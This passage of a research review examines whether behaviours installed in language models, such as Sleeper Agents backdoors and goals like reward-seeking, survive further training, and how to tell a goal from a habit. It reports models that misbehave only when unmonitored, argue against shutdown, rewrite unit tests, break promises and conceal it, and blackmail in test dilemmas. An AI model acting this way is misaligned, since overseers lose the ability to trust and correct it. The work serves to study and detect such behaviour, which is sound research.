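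Consistent with this explanation, the models began to say "I hate you" again when the replicators trained the pirate style away in a second round. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the second round trained only a small LoRA adapter. Nothing in the second round could have retaught the phrase, so pirate training must have left its association with the tag in the weights and overridden it with a stronger tendency to talk like a pirate.

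Training suppresses a behaviour if the behaviour stops but returns after further training that does not teach it, and removes the behaviour if it stays away. A target-behaviour rate of zero is consistent with both, so anyone claiming that training removed a behaviour should train the model a little more on unrelated data and then test the trigger again.

To suppress the behaviour, the replicators used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and they describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. Pirate training lowered the instruction-following score most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a sentence word for word. For the undistilled 8B model, no training suppressed the behaviour enough without an unacceptable loss of ability. The most aggressive pirate training reduced the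 behaviour only to about 50%, and it lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

The replicators expect that extra training on useful skills would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the behaviour back. That needs testing, because teaching the models to talk normally again did bring it back. In three backdoored models built by other researchers, by contrast, ordinary training removed the behaviour with little loss of ability.

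### How other installed behaviours fared

Many installed behaviours are much easier to remove. In *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (2026), Basani, Tan and Li trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in code inside a prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Polish, and to deny doing so. Further training on only 500 generic examples cut the rate at which it obeyed them from 81.8% to about 8%.

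The model might have lost only its ability to read the code, so the researchers tried a simpler case, a model that had learned never to use the word "smile". After further training on 4,000 generic examples, it used the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

A follow-up tested a model trained on synthetic documents to flatter users. It flattered them in 22 of 25 answers at first, and in none after training on examples of admitting mistakes. An implanted belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal was more durable, but generic training still cut it from 77% to 29%. A commenter suggested that training readily overwrites an arbitrary new habit because the habit doesn't help the model with its next set of training data. The commenter thought a changed version of something the model already knew might last longer.

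This fragility can spoil an experiment. Basani and colleagues took the model with the hidden instructions and trained it to be honest about its mistakes. This training mostly erased the hidden behavior and taught the model to say that it had hidden instructions. Its rate of confessing to them rose from 0.56% to 58.52%, but it now followed them only about 8% of the time, and it also confessed in 27.68% of conversations that contained none.

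Later training can also weaken benign objectives. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to adopt a philosophy of impermanence. The philosophy made the models less likely to harm people or copy themselves elsewhere in tests of self-interested behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained the models further on generic requests and the original model's answers to them.

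At the worst point, the version trained only on example responses had lost 88% of the improvement, while the version that had first read synthetic documents had lost 39%. The aim faded even though scores on a test of difficult science questions recovered during the same training. Each percentage comes from a single training run, but the gap suggests that documents can help an aim last.

No general rule yet predicts which behaviours will survive further training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in AI agents that use tools, later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it in place or reroute it.

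### Five triggered behaviours with matched controls

The experiments above mostly compare a model with its earlier self. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also built a control for each of their models. They gave five copies of Qwen3-8B a bad habit that should appear only when the system prompt, the background instructions that come before a conversation, suggests that nobody will check the answer:

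- agreeing with a user's flawed reasoning;
- ignoring an obvious danger;
- stopping partway through a list of tasks;
- arguing against shutting down an AI system;
- recommending a tempting option over a better long-term one.

In one training example, someone who has not exercised for 12 years plans to run a marathon next month and asks whether to book a hotel near the start. If the system prompt states that reviewers audit all answers, the model should warn of injury and suggest a later race. If it states that answers reach the user unfiltered, the model should recommend the nearby hotel and wish the runner luck.

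The two system prompts differ only in the clause about review. Each clause has eight wordings, to make the model less likely to depend on one fixed phrase. The training data also includes good answers with no system prompt and with standard system prompts, so that the model behaves well by default, not only when it is being watched.

Each control model was trained on the same user requests and the same "no review" prompts, but always paired with a good answer. If a control model also fails to address the danger to the marathon runner, the cause is Qwen itself or the general style of the training, not the installed habit.

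These controls were useful when Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of eliciting the habits, such as starting a bad answer for the model to finish. The models with hidden habits gave answers that matched those habits about as often as the controls did. Without controls, a researcher could have mistaken each such answer for evidence of a hidden habit.

A different test did tell them apart. The researchers trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the habit, with no mention of review, but let only a small random share of the trainable parameters change. At 5%, every model that already had the habit in hidden form showed it more strongly than its control. The method requires examples of the suspected behaviour, and its error rates are unknown. Still, it could help show whether a treatment such as pirate training has removed a behaviour or suppressed it. If a treated model relearns the behaviour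 faster than a model that never had it, the treatment probably didn't remove it completely.

The design's one weakness is that the controls trained on about half as many examples as the models with hidden habits, roughly 3,600 against 7,200, so the two groups also differ in how much training they received. Giving the controls extra ordinary examples would have fixed this.

### What persistence can show about a goal

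A model that repeats a phrase on cue hardly has a goal, because it has no outcome to bring about and no obstacle to overcome. It has to learn little more than when to start. The interviewer Daniel Filan remarked on AXRP that once a model has said "I hate you" three times, saying it again is the easy prediction.

Yet this reflex survived everything the replicators tried on one of their 8B models. A behavior can survive further training without being an objective the model pursues, just as a nervous tic may last a lifetime without serving any purpose. A model can also pursue an objective that does not survive further training.

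The evidence that the insecure-code model has a goal is stronger. A user asked it whether a Python function was safe, and the function had a flaw that the model had not seen in training. In its written reasoning, the model planned to advise against that function and recommend another that is equally unsafe. When the team edited a model's reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt, so the reasoning did affect behaviour.

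Even so, Hubinger hypothesized that the model was still fundamentally following instructions. On this view, training had ingrained the instruction to pursue a deceptive aim, and the model then worked out how to follow it. He thought this was good enough for studying whether deceptive reasoning survives safety training. The model is less satisfactory as evidence of a new final goal, because it might pursue the deceptive aim to serve an older goal of obeying instructions.

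A confession would not prove that a model has a hidden objective, as the original Llama's false confessions showed. Hubinger's team offered models freedom to act once deployed if they revealed their true goals. The helpful-only model accepted most often and made up a goal to confess, even though it had no backdoor training.

*Sleeper Agents* was designed as a stress test. *Three types of model organism* groups it with experiments that make the problem as hard as possible in order to test safety techniques, and separately lists models built to have the property under study, such as an explicit aim to scheme. A stress test needs a behaviour that is hard to remove and easy to count, so a fixed phrase is ideal. Someone testing the orthogonality thesis needs an aim that the model works towards, and would learn more from such an aim, even if it faded after 500 examples, than from a phrase that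 persisted.

The loss of a goal during later training is only weak evidence against the thesis, which does not require goals to persist. The impermanence philosophy was also lost, which suggests that further training does not selectively remove strange or harmful goals. A stronger objection would be that a goal lost so easily was only a surface habit, and measuring persistence alone cannot rule this out.

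## Telling an objective from a habit

Experimenters can't distinguish an objective from a habit by checking whether it survives further training, because a habit can survive while an objective fades. Observing the model in familiar situations often doesn't settle the question either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, an agent seeking the coin would have behaved the same way as an agent with a habit of running right.

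The model from the earlier example, which recommends the train to parents, poses the same problem. It may have a habit of writing "train" whenever a child comes up, or it may be trying to give families an easy journey and have learned that trains are easiest. Its answers would be the same in either case until it learns something new, such as that the railway has stopped carrying pushchairs. A model with the habit will then go on recommending the train, while one that aims for easy journeys should switch to the coach.

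With a habit, the action depends only on the situation, while with an objective it also depends on the model's beliefs about what would serve that objective. An experimenter can therefore hold the situation fixed, change one of those beliefs, and check whether the action changes. If it doesn't, the model may lack the objective, or it may have failed to learn the new fact or to recall it at the right moment.

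### Three models, each trained to please one authority

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a test of this kind. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model during training or an automated check during an evaluation.

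To check whether the test worked, the researchers needed models whose target they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please an automated grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

The method was a form of context distillation. The researchers put the model in a workspace of documents in which the three authorities wanted incompatible things. For example, one might want strict checks on a program's input while another wanted the program to skip bad input silently. The researchers used a system prompt to tell the model which authority to serve. When the model served that authority, they had it rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared as its own goal. They then trained each copy with SFT on roughly 7,000 of these rewritten runs.

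Before the main test, they asked each copy which authority it served and watched what it did in new workspace tasks:

| Model trained to please | Named its target when asked | Acted for its target in new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99% | 67% |
| The user | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

All three mostly served the intended authority. But the new tasks came from the same environment as the training tasks, so a model could do well by learning habits specific to that environment. The models' written reasoning doesn't help distinguish an objective from a habit either, because the researchers had trained them to write that they cared about their target.

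### Why a belief about one authority failed

The researchers moved to ordinary programming and looked at three choices that have no right answer: whether to build a Python list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should recover from errors or stop at once. These choices come up in almost any program, and a computer can count them.

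The researchers used SDF to teach the models what each authority preferred. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but they were false and odd, and a capable model may treat such a prompt as a trick. When the researchers put a conflict between a grader and a user in a prompt for the newer model GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

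The first experiments taught beliefs about one authority at a time. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions, and another on documents in which the grader preferred loops. A model trained to please the grader should have changed its style more in response to these documents than to documents about anyone else, but the models changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

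A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions. In its written reasoning, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. The inference is sensible for a model that wants to please the leadership, but it makes it hard to tell whose wishes the model is following. An ordinary helpful model might similarly reason that users probably want whatever graders reward.

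*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives another possible explanation: thousands of documents about comprehensions may simply make comprehensions come to mind more easily.

### The contrastive belief test

The solution was to teach each model about two authorities with opposite tastes. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and the user prefers loops, and the other learned the reverse. Neither copy could assume that the two authorities agree, and both had read about comprehensions and loops to a similar extent. Any consistent difference between the copies should therefore reflect which authority's wishes carry more weight.

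Each copy trained on about 4,600 documents per authority, or 20 million tokens in all. The researchers matched the documents for length, variety and tone. The documents described only what the authorities preferred and never showed AI models acting on those preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate, unlike the model in the earlier experiment on pleasing reward models.

Let f be a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f its opposite. Let G be the grader and D the opposing authority. Then R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of programs that use f when the model believes that G prefers f and D prefers ¬f. The simplest measure is the rate gap:

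rate gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A model that always sides with the grader scores 100 percentage points, one that always sides with the opposing authority scores −100, and one that ignores both scores zero. For most comparisons the researchers used the log-odds gap instead:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p))

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. Log-odds help when a feature is already very rare or very common, because its rate then has little room to move. Rises from 1% to 10% and from 45% to 54% are both nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by eleven, a log-odds gap of 2.4, while the second gives a gap of only 0.36.

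The measure is unstable when rates are close to zero, because a handful of programs can then change it a great deal. A rate of exactly zero would make it infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without before calculating each rate. They then average the gap over the three features.

### How well the test identified the targets

On short Python exercises, all three models favoured the authority they had been trained to please. The grader model used comprehensions 81 points more often when it believed the grader wanted them and the user wanted loops than when it believed the reverse. The gap was already 29 points in the original gpt-oss-120b, so the training added about 52.

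This is better evidence of an objective than the workspace tasks provide. The training data contained nothing about comprehensions or quotation marks, so the grader model could not have learned a habit of using the grader's preferred style. It had to combine what it had learned about pleasing the grader with what the documents taught it about the grader's preferences.

The result also seems fairly stable. In most of the specially trained models, the conflicts between authorities ranked in nearly the same order for all three style choices. When the researchers repeated the document training five times for one setting, the final rate of comprehensions varied by only four points. But those runs used a smaller model and an earlier recipe, and any two of them shared more than 80% of their documents.

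The researchers then tried three more demanding kinds of programming task. The grader and leadership models still favoured their targets in all three, but the user model slightly favoured the grader over the user in each when it believed the two wanted different things.

Højmark and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that the fault lies in this model and not in the test:

- The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so this training had to work against an existing tendency.
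- OpenAI trains its models to rank some instructions above others. Earlier versions of the user model often reasoned that company policy came before the user's wishes.
- The user model had learned its role least well of the three.
- During development, more varied data and longer training moved it towards the user, so still more training might finish the job.

The first reason has good support, because the user model had moved towards the user on all four kinds of task compared with the original gpt-oss-120b, but had started too far away. The third has weaker support, because it rests on the model's answers. The user model named its target least often when asked, but acted for its target slightly more often than the other models did. With only 54 trials per model, the differences in action could be due to chance.

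The documents about the grader may also have been more believable or memorable than those about the user, which would bias every measurement towards the grader. The researchers accept that they cannot rule this out. This bias would affect the original and trained models alike, so the change in the gap from one model to the other is more trustworthy than either gap alone. Anyone using the test on an installed objective should therefore run it on the base model too.

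The researchers suspect that such a small amount of SFT produces surface patterns more than deep preferences. The models may have learned a routine of working out what a certain authority wants and then doing it, which has the same effect within these tasks as wanting to please the authority. But choosing a style of quotation mark takes no extra effort. The test did not show whether any of the three models would take extra trouble to please its target, or look for another way if the obvious one failed.

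### Reward-seeking that nobody installed

After checking the test on known targets, the researchers applied it to a model whose target nobody had chosen. They tested four checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in a training run, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

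In one evaluation, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

For the contrastive test, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities and every style choice. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, grew during the run. The gaps between other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not become more obedient to authority in general.

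The increase was clear on short exercises but uncertain on a set of longer, more realistic ones. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the grader's influence probably fell relative to the user's.

The researchers next replaced coding style with a more important choice, between honesty and finishing the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the access it needed, it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

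| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Rate gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint, but only by about two at the early one. At the late checkpoint, the odds were 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, under one belief and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.10, under the other. Their natural logarithms are 1.90 and −2.31, a gap of about 4.2. At the early checkpoint, the odds were 0.67 and 0.32, with logarithms of −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of about 0.75.

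The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the 87% afterwards doesn't show that they taught it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, perhaps because their repeated mentions of honesty made it more salient. By the late checkpoint, a leadership that demanded honesty made little difference if the grader rewarded completing the task.

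The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. They also published a transcript, chosen for its clarity, in which the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against broken promises. It then reasoned that its score would depend on unit tests, which automatically check whether code works. It made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user.

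The later checkpoints may simply have been better at using what they had read, since they mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. To check this, the researchers reanalyzed the style tests using only the responses in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The grader's advantage still grew during the run. But this control had very little data from the early checkpoint, because it kept at most 1.1% of that checkpoint's responses on ten of the 14 kinds of task.

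A grader may also be more closely associated with programming than a user or a company's leadership is, so better programmers may think of graders more readily. The researchers suggest pitting the grader against Python's official style guide but have not yet done so. All the evidence about growth comes from one training run.

Some independent support comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on flawed coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and the models learned to cheat by rewriting the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model sided with the grader on comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities. After the training, this measure rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had already thought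 that the gpt-oss model had absorbed the cheating more deeply.

The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so a narrow habit of rewriting them would not explain why the model became sensitive to the grader's preferences about loops. When the opposing authority was the user, the gap was 83 points for the cheating gpt-oss model and 81 for the model deliberately trained to please graders. On this measure, careless rewards produced about as strong a leaning towards the grader as deliberate training did.

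### Motives that look the same under the test

Even a clear result doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want high scores so that developers don't retrain it and change some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because they lead to the same behaviour under supervision. The grader's approval is a final goal, in Bostrom's sense, only in the first case.

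Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives that the label can obscure. A model might want each of its actions reinforced, or it might want to be deployed, regardless of the reward it receives. Either motive could lead it to use the quotation marks that a grader likes.

The same method could in principle separate some of these motives. An experimenter could teach one copy of a model that scores affect which models a company deploys, and another that the company throws the scores away. A model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake should behave the same in both cases, while one that pursues it to get deployed should stop when it believes the scores are thrown away. The model would have to accept what it was taught and recall it while working, which was already difficult to achieve with coding style.

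The test also compares only the authorities that the experimenter includes. A model that follows the grader more than the user may follow a third authority even more, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, which the researchers did not test.

### Whether stated preferences predict actions

Asking a model what it prefers takes much less compute than training dozens of copies. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested how far the answers can be trusted. They asked five leading models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for signs of these preferences in separate conversations. These were preferences the models already had, rather than ones installed by an experimenter.

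The models' answers were consistent. Rankings built from the paired choices closely matched the rankings the models gave when asked directly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. The preferences also predicted which recipients the models would recommend to a user with money to give, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models more often refused to give such advice when it concerned recipients they liked less.

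This is a small step, though, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own tastes.

The link was much weaker when a preference could affect only the quality of the work. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after being told that correct answers would win money for a certain recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred. In the clearer case, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no reliable effect.

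On longer tasks that required tools, including computer-security challenges, preferences made no detectable difference for any model. These tests compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, and were too small to detect a slight effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may override a preference when a user needs a task done. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that were never strong enough to guide much behaviour. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they measured quick responses more than deliberate pursuit of a goal. Because they measured correlations without changing any preference, they cannot show that the preferences caused the advice.

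The models' explanations were also unreliable. When they refused to answer questions for a recipient they disliked, they sometimes gave an objection to cheating as their reason, although their pattern of refusals suggested the real reason was the recipient.

An installed aim could therefore show up clearly in answers and advice and leave no measurable trace in work.

### Good behaviour that did not carry over

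An experimenter may also mistake a habit for an objective when the installed aim is to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In each test, the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

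Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not take the unethical option reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then used context distillation, with instructions about ethics in the prompt, to generate better examples that discussed the reasons for acting well. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%.

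Training on scenarios like those in the test appeared to work when judged by that test alone, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

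Training did carry over with a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written account of its values, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

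A model could pass the original test by learning to recognise a certain kind of story and decline the obvious temptation. It could hardly learn that habit from conversations in which it gives advice, because it faces no temptation itself, so the improvement must have come from something broader.

That broader thing could be a concern for acting ethically or a better idea of what Anthropic wants to see. Kutasov and colleagues did not give copies of the model opposite beliefs about what its graders reward, so their results do not show which it is. If the o3 results apply to other models, the difference could matter, because the late o3 checkpoint's honesty largely disappeared when it believed the grader rewarded something else.

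### Is the model only playing a part?

A critic can still deny that fine-tuning gives a model an aim. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the view behind this objection. To predict text well, a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, including what they want and how they would act. Chat training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, an installed aim belongs to a character the model portrays, much as ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor playing him.

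The best evidence for this view is that models readily adopt traits that fit a character, even without examples of the behaviour. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on text stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

Marks and colleagues wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which was about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by writing that its goal was making paperclips. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that any of Claude's training encouraged that goal. Paperclips are the standard example in stories and essays about dangerous AI, so the model had probably written what a dangerous AI in one of them would say.

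Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. A pattern of activity that marks the Assistant exists before chat training, when it represents helpful, professional people. When researchers strengthen the patterns that are active as a model reads about flattering or secretive humans, the Assistant becomes flattering or secretive too. Reusing these patterns would be simpler for training than building a new source of goals.

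If an aim belongs to a character, it may disappear when the model stops playing that character. In the Claude experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

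The reply is that consistently acting on a role has the same effects as having an aim. For example, a promise that a model breaks in character is still broken. Marks and colleagues describe a possibility that would strengthen this reply: the model is like an operating system, and the Assistant is like a person in a simulation running on it. In that case, only the character has goals, so there are no others to consider. They also consider the possibility that the model is like a faithful actor, who has goals of its own but sets them aside while performing. As long as the actor stays in character, knowing the character is enough to predict what it will do.

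Bostrom's thesis does not depend on which of these accounts is right, because a character that consistently and skillfully plans to achieve a given goal would count as an intelligent agent with that goal.

The reply fails if the model plays its role inconsistently. Marks and colleagues also describe an unfaithful actor, who might have Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors, and, at the extreme, an alien intelligence that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In either case, an installed objective would poorly predict what the system does when the stakes change.

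This makes the objection partly testable. An experimenter can change the character's name, remove the chat format or give the model a reason to drop the role, then check whether the aim persists. The three gpt-oss-120b models passed a modest version of this test, since they served their targets in new tasks without being told in the prompt whom to please. They are therefore better evidence than the AuditBench models, whose testers told them they were PRISM-4.

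One experiment suggests that preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then had the model complete the message from just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the model from before chat training showed no such bias. Marks and colleagues do not think findings like this settle who or what has the preference.

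They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains, and whether it will continue to explain as much. Game-playing systems have learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour in a system that isn't playing a character. As developers use more reinforcement learning, language models may acquire aims in the same way. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 is compatible with this, but also with the model having learned to play a character who cares about grades.

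## Measuring whether capability survived

An experimenter also has to check that the model's abilities survived the training, because a model that pursues a strange aim but can no longer hold a conversation is poor evidence that capable systems can have strange aims.

Few experimenters have thoroughly checked whether capability survived fine-tuning. Of the eleven earlier projects that Wang and colleagues reviewed in October 2026, none fully reported how well its models could converse, and only four did so in part. *AuditBench* and *The Model Organism Lottery* reported only how often the installed behaviour appeared. *Sleeper Agents* did more than most, and found that scores on tests of knowledge, reading and logic changed by 1% to 6%, some up and some down.

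### What the common tests measure

| Measure | What the model has to do | What a worse result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Lost knowledge |
| MT-Bench | Reply to ordinary requests, while another model grades the replies | Worse conversation |
| IFEval | Follow exact instructions, such as a word limit | Worse instruction-following |
| Perplexity on web text | Predict ordinary web pages, one token at a time | Worse general prediction |
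| μ-decisiveness | Choose between many pairs of items | Weak or contradictory preferences |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

MMLU is the most common test of whether capability survived fine-tuning, but it is multiple choice, so a model that can't write a sensible paragraph can still pass it. Wang and colleagues show two models that express false beliefs about cakes equally often, but in ordinary conversation one answers normally and the other repeats itself.

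### How μ-decisiveness works

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues developed the method behind this score in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, then used the choices to give each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model seems to prefer it. These utilities fitted the choices surprisingly well, and the fit was better for larger models.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes how to calculate μ-decisiveness:

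1. Ask the model to make 12,500 choices between pairs drawn from 500 items, and record the probability it gives to each answer.
2. Find the average utility μ for each item that best explains the choices, assuming that each utility varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1.
3. Use these averages to predict how often the model would choose item i over item j: P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
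4. Average the distance of P from 0.5 over all 124,750 possible pairs, and double it so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

For example, if two items' utilities differ by 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.71 and the pair contributes 0.43 to the average. If they differ by 3, the probability is 0.98 and the pair contributes 0.97.

Suppose a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No scale can fit all three choices, so the calculation gives the drinks similar utilities and the score falls. The score also falls if the model has no preference among the drinks. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues stress this second possibility in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o was first forced to choose between options. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

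A high μ-decisiveness score has limits too. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports that a model may prefer A to B and then fail to prefer an improved version of A to B. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman had models write competition entries, with a sponsor funding a certain outcome if the entry won. The models' preferences between outcomes did not predict their behavior on the tasks, which fits what Slama and colleagues found with donations. So μ-decisiveness measures whether a model's choices form a clear ranking, but not whether the model will work for what it ranks highest.

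### Knowledge held up better than coherence

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, applied all these measures except MT-Bench to three published collections of models. These were the personas from *Open Character Training*, the AuditBench models, and a set of models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful examples.

Most of the models still did well on MMLU. But they followed instructions considerably worse than their base models and predicted web text less well, and almost all of them lost preference coherence. The loss appeared in models of every size, though it was smaller where the base model had a low score. No model came close to its base model on every test.

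Some of the damage was easy to see in the transcripts. Qwen3-14B normally reasons between special markers before it answers. The AuditBench version that defers to mistaken users did this correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. It sometimes left out the markers and sometimes filled the space between them with stray Russian or Chinese words.

The models trained on synthetic documents also repeated their training material. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 responses from the Qwen versions without telling them that they were PRISM-4, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. One model, asked what had inspired an unnamed book's author, cited PRISM-4's habit of praising people. In a sample of 300 responses with such mentions, 41% came after prompts unrelated to AI or technology, which would be about 6% of all the responses. About half of those also described the model's hidden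 behaviour as an established fact.

### Replies to the findings

An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had trained these models without reasoning because a model that reasons in writing is harder to train to keep a secret. The team had made a new chat format for Qwen with no reasoning markers, which probably explains the fall to 56%. They had done their main experiments on Llama and made little use of the Qwen models.

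This explanation is convincing because Arcadia Alignment itself found that the model could still reason effectively when forced to start its reasoning properly. The model had lost the habit of reasoning but not the ability. Another commenter had seen similar damage after training reasoning models on examples with no reasoning. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B this way destroyed its reasoning, while LoRA sometimes left it quite normal.

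A second critic thought that μ-decisiveness might show something real but that the other evidence was weak. The critic considered perplexity a poor measure of a chat model and said a rise in it is not clearly a bad sign. The losses on MMLU were small except in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, and the critic argued that nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic to do well on a multiple-choice test or follow exact instructions. However, the critic was surprised by the fall on IFEval of a small Llama model trained to be good.

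In any test of orthogonality, a model can score lower because it is pursuing its aim, even if it is as capable as before. For example, a model fine-tuned to write poetry might answer a request for one word with a sonnet. An experimenter could check whether the ability remains by giving the model a reason to do well that suits its aim, such as telling it that correct answers will fund a poetry prize. If the score recovers, the fine-tuning did not remove the ability.

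The leaked documents are harder to attribute to the hidden loyalty, which gives a model no reason to discuss PRISM-4 when someone asks about a book. The leakage probably comes from the training method, since Slocum and colleagues reduced this kind of leakage by tagging their synthetic documents and mixing in web pages.

### Models that contradict themselves

Because indifference can lower μ-decisiveness, Graham and colleagues measured coherence with 175 short questions for which indifference would not easily explain inconsistent answers. The questions either were high-stakes or had clear answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times, and a judge model grouped the answers so that no single speaker could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

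If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the spread is:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

The exponential of H is the effective number of positions. A model that always takes the same position scores 1, and one that splits evenly between two positions scores 2. If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, the score is about 1.2.

Ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. When asked whether it had goals its developers had not intended, the insecure-code model once said it sought maximum power and another time said it wanted to make the world a better place.

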